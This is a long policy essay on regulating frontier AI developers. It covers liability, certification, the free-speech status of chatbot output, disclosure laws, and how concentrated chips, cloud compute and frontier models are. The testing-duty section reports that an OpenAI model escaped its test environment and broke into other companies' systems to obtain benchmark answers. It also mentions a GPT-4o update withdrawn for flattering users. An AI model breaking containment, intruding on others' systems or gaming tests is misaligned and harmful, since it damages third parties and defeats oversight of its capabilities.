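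If criminals used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer in tort for the criminals' misuse, even if the model had been essential to the attack. The protection would not cover a break-in during the developer's own tests, because no customer would have misused the model. Telephone companies enjoyed a similar immunity, but a developer would have to earn it by taking precautions. Developers might choose the least demanding certifier. Ball would rely on the government to prevent this by overseeing the certifiers, which would require some of the expertise that the government lacks.

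Hadfield would begin with a compulsory register. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used for training, which tests they ran and what dangers they know about. Registration would not require passing any test. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so much of the enforcement would come from customers refusing to buy one. Officials could suspend a registration to take a dangerous model out of use quickly.

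Once officials know more, Hadfield would create what she and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark call regulatory markets. The government would set the result it wants, such as that a model must not help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise the tests, and each developer would have to choose a regulator. Unlike Ball's certifiers, these regulators would have to show the government that their methods achieve the result.

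Congress has considered a version of this idea. A June 2026 draft, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would have required large developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit them twice a year. The verifiers would have judged both whether a developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

Law professor Zephyr Teachout is suspicious of new arrangements that the industry itself requests. Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that existing law already reaches dangerous products. Injured people can sue for negligence or a defective product, and securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to investors. Investors avoid businesses that face ruinous claims, so the threat of a lawsuit can stop a dangerous product before anyone builds it. An industry also has a harder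 time capturing many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs than a single federal agency. Teachout would strengthen these laws first and add safety rules on top of them. In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Lawsuits probably deter ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. A developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model helped an attacker. Incident reports and test records would help them, so a disclosure law would be a useful addition to liability. Broad immunity would be too much to give developers in exchange for safety standards that nobody has yet shown to work.

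### What danger does not justify

Unlike the communications rationales, hazard directly supports the testing duty. Incident reporting has the strongest support, because the 2026 break-ins have already shown a need for it. Requiring government permission for every release would need much better evidence both that the danger is large and that officials can recognize a dangerous model when they test it.

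Hazard is mostly a reason against imposing the *access duty*, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview showed. A safety law would also leave much of a developer's private power untouched. A company could pass every test and still cut off a competitor, overcharge a hospital or close the account of a political group it disliked. Expensive safety rules might increase that power by keeping smaller rivals out, which is one reason the laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies.

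The hazard rationale supports the *content duty* only in narrow cases where the content creates a physical danger. It could justify a rule that stops a model from giving expert help with a nerve agent, but not one that requires balanced answers about tax policy. The Illinois bill excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, so a developer would not be responsible if its model repeated a chemistry textbook. Even a law concerned only with safety may face a free speech challenge if it requires developers to publish their risk assessments.

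A regulator cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable for these models, but it will not help if the developer is in a country that does not require testing.

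## Does regulating a frontier developer regulate speech?

Many lawyers argue that frontier developers have a free speech defence against regulation because chatbots produce words. A chemical plant has no such defence against a requirement to plan for a chlorine leak. If courts accept the developers' defence, legislators would have more need of a special rationale for regulating AI, like the cable bottleneck in *Turner*. Otherwise, they could regulate AI much as New York regulated milk, and would hardly need to borrow from communications law.

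### Why a model's answers might be speech

The main arguments for free-speech protection rely on the rights of people who read a model's answers, people who use it to write, and people who build it. They do not require the model itself to have rights. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson set out all three arguments in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) and thought the users' rights probably mattered most.

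Readers have a First Amendment right to receive information. In *AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper, Barthold (2026) relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The magazine in the case came from China, so the decision rested on the American reader's rights. Barthold infers that it does not matter who or what produced the text. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights. If the state blocks the answer, she loses information she was looking for, whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker.

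Barthold argues from *Smith v. California* (1959) that regulating only the developer can still restrict speech. The case concerned a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who is liable for every book on the shelves will stock fewer lawful ones, leaving the public with fewer to read. A developer liable for every bad answer would similarly make its model refuse more questions.

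Users can also speak through a model. The digital rights group EFF points out that a chatbot's output often reflects its user's instructions. Somebody who has a model draft a leaflet, then edits and prints it, is speaking as much as somebody who types one. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked, on free speech grounds, a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). But a campaign's right to run an advertisement does not necessarily protect the company whose model made the pictures.

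Developers make expressive choices when they pick training data, set training goals and decide what a model should refuse. In early 2024 Google's image generator drew Asian Vikings and racially diverse Founding Fathers. Barthold notes that people were angry because they assumed Google controlled the message, and Google promptly changed it. A developer can make expressive choices without choosing every answer individually. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they had let almost anyone march and had not edited the marchers' messages.

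FIRE warns that if AI output is not speech, the government would have "vast power, without any constitutional limit" over what people can say and learn. This is a good reason to worry about a law that dictates how models describe an election, but a much weaker objection to a law that requires a developer to test whether its model can break into a hospital's computers.

### Why they might not be

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates anything when a model answers a question. Unlike the makers of a video game, who write its story, the developers of a general-purpose model build it to produce almost any statement, including many they have never considered and would reject. In his view, the answer doesn't express the developer's ideas, just as a child's remark doesn't express its parents' ideas. It isn't the user's speech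 either, because asking a question is different from answering it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, the social media case. She thought the First Amendment would protect an AI tool that carries out a choice people have made, such as removing posts that support a particular candidate. But a platform's owners might tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human had then made an expressive choice. She did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion. Barthold complains that courts have nevertheless treated her question as a conclusion, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, did in 2025.

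Her example fits some chatbot answers better than others. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a long document describing the values it wants its models to have. When a model declines to take sides on abortion because its developer trained it to, it is carrying out a person's choice. But nobody at the company chose for the model to invent a court case in a legal brief. A court could therefore protect a developer's decisions about its model's character without treating every sentence the model writes as the developer's speech.

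An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a test, borrowed from the Copyright Office, for when AI output counts as a person's speech. It depends on how much the person contributed to the output and how far they could have predicted it. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her prose would pass, but a campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to attack certain politicians and lets them write and post thousands of messages would not.

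The test may be too strict for free speech law. Refusing copyright to an AI-generated picture leaves everyone free to print it, but refusing it First Amendment protection could let the state ban it. The law already treats the two differently, since people have a right to publish bare facts even though nobody can copyright them.

The essay also disputes the argument from readers' rights, but that argument survives even if Salib is right that nobody is speaking. The essay notes that the leading cases involved human speakers and that one court refused to recognize a right to listen to captive monkeys, but a person can learn far more from a chatbot than from a monkey. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a broad claim by listeners who could not identify particular speech that the government had kept from them. A person whose question goes unanswered because of a state law,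 however, can identify exactly what she wanted to know.

### Can the law treat a chatbot as a product?

People who have been harmed often try to avoid the speech question by suing over a defective product. Tone (2026), a FIRE writer, reports in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

Tone's main precedent against product liability claims is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms for dinner and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Courts used similar reasoning to reject claims that Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song had caused suicides. Tone adds that a developer, unlike a newspaper,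 cannot check each sentence before readers see it, so a developer facing such claims might have to block whole subjects.

Unlike a mushroom guide, a chatbot can remember that a user is 14, keep a conversation going for hours and send a message when the user stops replying. A state can regulate some of these features without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. Barthold accepts that a state can regulate a developer's data practices and cybersecurity.

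One way to tell whether a claim targets speech is to ask whether the harm depends on what the words mean. When a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide, they blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the court answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." The same would be true of a claim that a chatbot encouraged a child to die, however the lawyers described it. A claim that a company stored a child's messages insecurely would not depend on their meaning, because the messages could be about anything.

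### *Garcia* and the cases since

The leading case on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went the other way, at least initially. A 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued for negligence and product liability, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes that she treated the app as a product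 for the purpose of the claims without ruling that it is one. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court could review it.

The judge in *Garcia* postponed the question of whether AI output is protected speech, although people often describe the case as a ruling that it is unprotected. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks the mother's claim would eventually have faced strict scrutiny because she alleged that the chatbot's words caused her son's death.

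Defamation suits avoid the problem, since the First Amendment does not protect defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT and ruled for OpenAI in 2025. In July 2026 Google failed to get a suit by Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These plaintiffs need a court to find that the company published a statement, whereas the mother in *Garcia* had a stronger case if the chatbot's output was nobody's speech. It will be awkward for courts to accept both positions, and for developers to claim an answer as their speech in one case and disown it in another.

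Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Minnesota law banning AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to do so, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. The judge did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

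### Security rules after *TikTok*

Even if AI output is speech, a law aimed at national security may face only intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. About 170 million Americans used the app, so the law threatened a large amount of speech.

In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. One of Congress's reasons for the law was that China could collect sensitive data about Americans. Because that concern has nothing to do with what anyone posts, the Court treated the law as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The government's other reason was that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not rely on this reason, which Lyons thinks should have been enough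 to strike down the law.

The decision would help a government defend a rule requiring developers to protect their models' parameters from foreign spies. It would help much less with a rule against models spreading foreign propaganda, because the danger would come from the message itself. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. The case concerned a foreign adversary's control of one company, and the government could point to a specific kind of data. A general claim that AI threatens national security would be a poor substitute for that evidence.

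### The testing duty: checking what a model can do

A duty to test for severe risks mainly regulates conduct. The developer gives the model a set of tasks and records how well it does, much as a car maker crash-tests a car. The test itself does not change the answers customers receive.

The case for lenient review is strongest when the danger comes from a model's actions rather than its words. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to the benchmark it was taking. Tone, who opposes most liability for chatbots' words, accepts that ordinary tort law suits this sort of damage. Even if the model used text to give its commands, they were no more speech than a stolen code that a burglar types into an alarm.

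Courts have separated what software does from what it communicates. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which concerned a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech because programmers can read and learn from it. But the law at issue targeted what the program did, so the court applied only intermediate scrutiny. Model parameters are a weaker candidate for protection than that program because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn much from them.

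Required tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are harder to classify. If a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous, the harm depends on what the words mean, so a developer could argue that the testing rule targets content. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court accepted that a ban on helping terrorist groups restricted speech when it stopped people from giving those groups training and advice, but it applied demanding scrutiny and upheld the ban.

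Barthold objects that when a product consists of speech, a "duty of care" is a duty to censor. This is a fair objection to a law that makes a developer liable whenever an answer contributes to harm. It is less convincing against a duty to run a test, because the developer can still decide what its model outputs afterwards. Courts would therefore probably apply rational basis review to a duty to test for hacking or loss of control, or intermediate scrutiny if they think the duty burdens speech.

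A rule that required government permission before release would be much riskier legally. Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, which stop people from speaking until an official approves. A developer that wanted to publish an open-weight model could argue that the rule requires a licence to publish, and the government would answer that it is licensing a machine. An emergency power to suspend a model that is already attacking computers would be easier to defend than routine approval of every model.

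### Published risk reports

A law that makes a company publish test results raises a separate problem, because it compels the company to speak, and freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts could apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government tells people what they must say. Commercial speech, such as advertising or information about a sale, usually gets the intermediate test from the *Central Hudson* case. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies to required statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Under it, the government has to show that the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this test survive.

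The first major dispute over AI concerns California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague.

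On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI claimed that California's real aim was to root out bias, but the language it cited came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law.

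Bernal was tempted to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test but chose *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to. California prevailed at this stage, but Bernal did not rule that its law is constitutional.

In its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants something close to rational basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The court had not published a decision as of November 28, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

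The ruling could affect some of SB 53's requirements more than others. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state can require a social media company to publish its existing content policies. Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework that it wrote for itself looks fairly similar. A report that a model entered an outside company's network on a certain date is also mostly factual, and the developer would send it to the government without having to publish it.

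Requirements to summarize catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies report on risks to children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required them to "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about whether AI could kill large numbers of people.

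California can answer that SB 53 concerns physical disasters, not content that might upset a child, and that it lets developers describe the risk in their own words. But the commercial speech argument that succeeded in defense of AB 2013 fits SB 53 less well. Training data summaries help customers choose a product, while catastrophic risk reports are mainly for people who may never buy one. A disclosure is harder to classify as commercial speech when it is further removed from a sale.

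Legislators could reduce the risk by asking for facts instead of opinions. Requiring a developer to report which tests it ran and what the model scored is safer than requiring it to say how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Legislators could also have developers send their assessments to a regulator in confidence, as Hadfield's register would, but this may not be enough. The reports in the children's case went to the state attorney general on request, and the court still treated them as compelled speech.

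Courts would therefore most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to rules requiring factual reports, with a real chance of strict scrutiny for rules requiring opinions about risk. Even if a developer persuaded a court to apply strict scrutiny to those opinions, it could still have to run the tests.

### The access duty: choosing customers

A duty to sell to all lawful customers regulates whom a company does business with. To defend it, the government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which upheld a law that cut off federal funding to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools argued that hosting the recruiters would send a message they disagreed with. The Supreme Court held that the law regulated conduct, because a school could host a recruiter and still criticize the military.

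Developers would rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. They could argue that a model also writes something new for each customer. But the designer planned to create each site personally, while a developer opens accounts automatically for millions of strangers, and few people would think that OpenAI endorses a church because it sells the church a subscription.

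If the duty covered only accounts, prices and service, a court would probably apply rational basis or intermediate scrutiny. If the developer also had to remove its model's refusals, strict scrutiny would be a serious possibility, because the developer could cite *Moody* and Judge Hinkle's June 2026 order in the Florida case.

### The content duty: changing the answers

A duty to limit or balance a model's answers regulates content directly. Lyons expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws that require neutral viewpoints or forbid messages about self-harm, and to strike them down. The government can still punish defamation, true threats, incitement and obscenity. It can also punish words that form part of a crime, so the First Amendment may not protect a chatbot's output when it coaches somebody through robbing a particular bank. *Paxton* offers a more lenient standard for laws that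 restrict minors' access to sexual material.

The best defence of a broader content duty is Salib's argument that nobody is speaking when an AI model produces text. That argument would defeat the developer's claim to editorial control, but readers could still object to the government controlling what they read. A law that made every chatbot praise the president's economic policy would distort what millions of people learn, even if no engineer wrote the praise.

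Politicians tend to notice this problem when their opponents write the rule. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. xAI alleged that the act compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, objected to requiring models to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). A developer could make the same objection to Senator Blackburn's proposed audits for political bias.

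### The rulings that could settle it

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 will probably come first. If the court applies *Zauderer*, California can defend most of SB 53 with some confidence. If it applies strict scrutiny, nearly every law that requires developers to publish something will be at risk of being struck down, at least in the western states. A narrow ruling about training data would leave open whether states can require risk reports.

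That decision will not determine whether a model's *answers* are speech, but a suit in a Florida federal court might. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University, and she disputes OpenAI's free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the case does not settle, as *Garcia* did, an appeals court may have to answer the question. But it could rule that help with a specific murder is unprotected whoever provides it, without deciding whether ordinary answers are speech.

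Only the Supreme Court can settle this question nationally. The most informative case would involve a law that restricts lawful answers a model gives to adults, because the justices could not avoid the question by pointing to children, a crime or a foreign adversary. They would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects words that no person chose, and whether the reader's interest in receiving those words is enough by itself to protect them.

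## How concentrated are computing power and frontier models, and will it last?

The scarcity, bottleneck and utility arguments all assume that a few companies control something other people need, and that nobody will soon offer an alternative. This is truer of some parts of the AI industry than others. A handful of companies control the production of advanced chips. Frontier models also come from only a few companies, but cheaper imitations have tended to follow within months.

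### Shares of each layer

Nvidia is the clear leader in AI chip design, though its share depends on what is counted. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's chips made up about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025, and provided more than 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80 percent of the market for high-end data-centre chips. Part of the difference may be due to Google, which ships the second-largest number of chips but uses most of them in its own data centres, so a count of chips on the open market would miss them. All these figures are rough because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about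 twice the low end.

Google is also the most serious challenger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, estimates that Google's chip shipments reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's dominance is spreading from training models to running them. Koh explains that customers also find it hard to leave Nvidia, even if a rival's chips are cheaper or faster, because building products with CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, ties their code to its hardware.

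**Chip making** is far more concentrated than chip design. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which would help if an earthquake or a war stopped production in Taiwan but would not give customers a second supplier. The main alternative is Huawei's separate supply chain in China, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

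**Cloud capacity.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing when Narechania and Sitaraman described it in 2024, and Ali put their combined share at about two-thirds in 2025. That figure covers all cloud computing, including shop websites and payroll systems, so it is only a loose guide to who controls AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's, so their share could be much larger within a few years.

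**Frontier models.** In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib count three companies at the frontier, or "maybe three and a half". The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and xAI is the possible half. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

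Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. They would therefore have little factual disagreement with a legislator who wants to regulate Nvidia or Amazon, and the main dispute is about model developers.

### What a natural monopoly is

Local telephone service was once a natural monopoly because one firm could supply it at lower total cost than several. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms split the total quantity Q into Q1 and Q2, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). This condition does not depend on how many companies are now in the market, so an industry with five competitors can still be a natural monopoly. The usual prediction in that case is that most of them will fail or merge.

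Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, applied this idea to AI before ChatGPT existed. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the developer gains customers. A developer with more users can therefore undercut its rivals. Narechania called such systems "computationally subadditive", meaning they satisfy the inequality above.

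The rest of the argument is that the first product on the market collects data from its customers, which its developer uses to improve it. The better product attracts more customers, who supply more data. A small early lead could then grow until no rival could catch up, even one with enough money to train its own model.

Goldstein and Salib test the cost argument with round numbers based loosely on OpenAI in 2025. In their example, training a leading model costs $1 billion, running it for customers costs $5 billion, and revenue is over $10 billion. The table extends the example to several developers. It assumes that they train equally good models and divide the customers evenly, and that total revenue stays at $10 billion.

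| Number of developers | Training | Running | Total cost | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | None |

By the strict definition this is a natural monopoly, despite the essay's title, because two developers pay for the same training twice and a single developer would save $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib's better point is that this waste is small relative to demand. It is a tenth of revenue, and customers could easily gain more than that from lower prices and better models. Both developers can also make money on these figures, so neither would be forced out.

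In one respect, the table makes competition look more profitable than it would be, because rivals cut prices. If they cut prices to the cost of running their models, revenue would fall to $5 billion and none of them would recover the cost of training. Differences between products might limit the price cuts, since some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and a company may pay for both. Goldstein and Salib think such differences make monopoly less likely. But they also consider it plausible that fierce competition will push prices close to the cost of running the models, leaving developers with profit margins of about 1 percent.

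The conclusion also depends heavily on the $1 billion training cost. With $10 billion of revenue and $5 billion of running costs, two developers can both break even only if each spends no more than $2.5 billion on training. If training cost $4 billion per developer, a single developer would earn $1 billion, while two would lose a combined $3 billion, and Narechania's prediction would look much more plausible.

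A developer's fixed costs also include experiments, failed training runs and researchers' salaries, so the cost of one successful run understates them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for running models for customers, and revenue has also grown quickly. Outsiders can't say which row of the table the industry is closest to without knowing how much of the spending is fixed and how much goes to serving customers.

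McNish (2026) thinks the strict definition of natural monopoly has misled people for decades and says economists turned the concept into "a unicorn" that they could describe in theory but never find. McNish proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly. A looser test makes sense for AI because the inequality can hold even where competition works fairly well, as in the second row of the table.

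### Fast followers and falling costs

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to Narechania is that a lead in AI doesn't last. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched two years later for $125 million. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century, the railways would not have been much of a monopoly, because a second company could soon have built a parallel line for a fraction of the price.

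A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), implies an even steeper fall in cost. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the $1 billion model two years later would cost about $28 million.

The best-known example fits the faster estimate closely. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after spending over $100 million to train it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a considerably better model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Halving every eight months would have reduced $100 million to about $16 million by then, and a sixfold annual gain would have reduced it to about $4 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that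 anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

They add that a model's ability rises slowly with compute, so a large improvement takes a training run many times bigger. A rival that spends far less than the leader therefore ends up only somewhat behind.

All this shows how cheaply a follower can match an *old* model. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis that Goldstein and Salib also cite. If that continued, the leader would be spending $8 billion on a run by the time its $1 billion model could be copied for $125 million. Entry would get easier every year for a company that only wants to sell older capabilities cheaply, but harder for one that wants the best model.

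Which of these matters depends on what customers need. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries will be happy with last year's model, but a bank may not be if its attackers are using this year's. If the leader has a monopoly, it covers only the tasks that only the newest models can do, but those could be the most valuable tasks.

### Does data from users still matter?

Goldstein and Salib think the feedback argument applied to an earlier kind of AI. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text. Since then they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends on good problems and a reliable way to check the solutions, and engineers can build both without customers.

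Giving users' approval too much weight in training can even make a model worse. This was part of the reason an update to GPT-4o became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, similarly argues that regulators' fears of monopoly through control of data are overstated, and warns that intervening early could itself harm competition.

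This is a strong answer to Narechania's 2022 version of the argument, but user data could become important again because many jobs have no answer key. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning to do an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. A developer whose agents already work inside thousands of companies would have a head start in such learning, though it might have to pay the people involved, and customers might refuse to let it keep the recordings.

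Feedback from using AI in AI research may now matter more than feedback from customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the leader can extend its lead without learning anything from customers. The lead could then compound much as Narechania feared, although a follower's research would also speed up once it had a comparable model.

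### Should the law leave some profit for the leader?

Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if frontier developers do charge more than they could in a fully competitive market. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is greatest when competition is moderate. A company with no competitors has little reason to improve its product, but a company whose rivals copy everything immediately can't recover what it spent on research.

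Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be close to that point. A developer that builds the best model can charge a premium for some months before competitors offer something similar for much less. Price regulation would reduce the reward for building the best model. It would also require officials to judge which research is worth paying for, even though leading scientists disagree about what will work.

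Narechania and Sitaraman argue against waiting because, in their view, the technology changes quickly but the basic structure of the supply chain does not, and delay gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves economically and politically. They also regard open-weight models as an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. A start-up that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, probably in a data centre owned by one of three companies.

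The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The innovation argument concerns companies that take risks to build something new, so it is a good reason not to cap the price of a frontier model but a much weaker reason to let a cloud company cut off a rival developer.

### How the predictions look in late 2026

Open-weight models still follow the frontier, with a lag that Goldstein and Salib put at about six months. In late 2026 the best ones, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind. This supports the claim about fast followers, but the figure compares open-weight models only with models the public can use.

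On December 4, Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's overall assessment of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the chart. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased November model two weeks earlier. If an open-weight model is six months behind the best public model, it is further behind the best model that exists. An unreleased model does not affect prices, since nobody can buy it, but it can speed up its developer's research.

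Chip controls threaten the followers more directly. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres restricts another source of supply. Chinese developers are turning to domestic chips, and Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips in its own data centre. If Chinese developers fall further behind, American customers will lose some of the cheap alternatives that Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on. Congress might have good security reasons to accept that, but it would be odd to then treat the resulting concentration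 as natural when American policy had partly caused it.

New entrants have succeeded before. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the research behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. They had help from very large investors, several of which sell chips or cloud computing. xAI, founded in 2023 and now owned by SpaceX, is a more recent entrant, but it is poor evidence that entry is easy because it needed something like Elon Musk's fortune. SpaceX has the largest data centre but not the best model, which suggests that compute alone is not enough.

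Prices fell steeply in the period Goldstein and Salib studied. OpenAI initially charged $10 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent to its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, that August. But a customer's bill also depends on how many tokens a job takes. If the new model needs four times as many, an eightfold price cut only halves the bill. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers competing for scarce chips might therefore raise prices even if none of them has a monopoly.

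### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute thresholds

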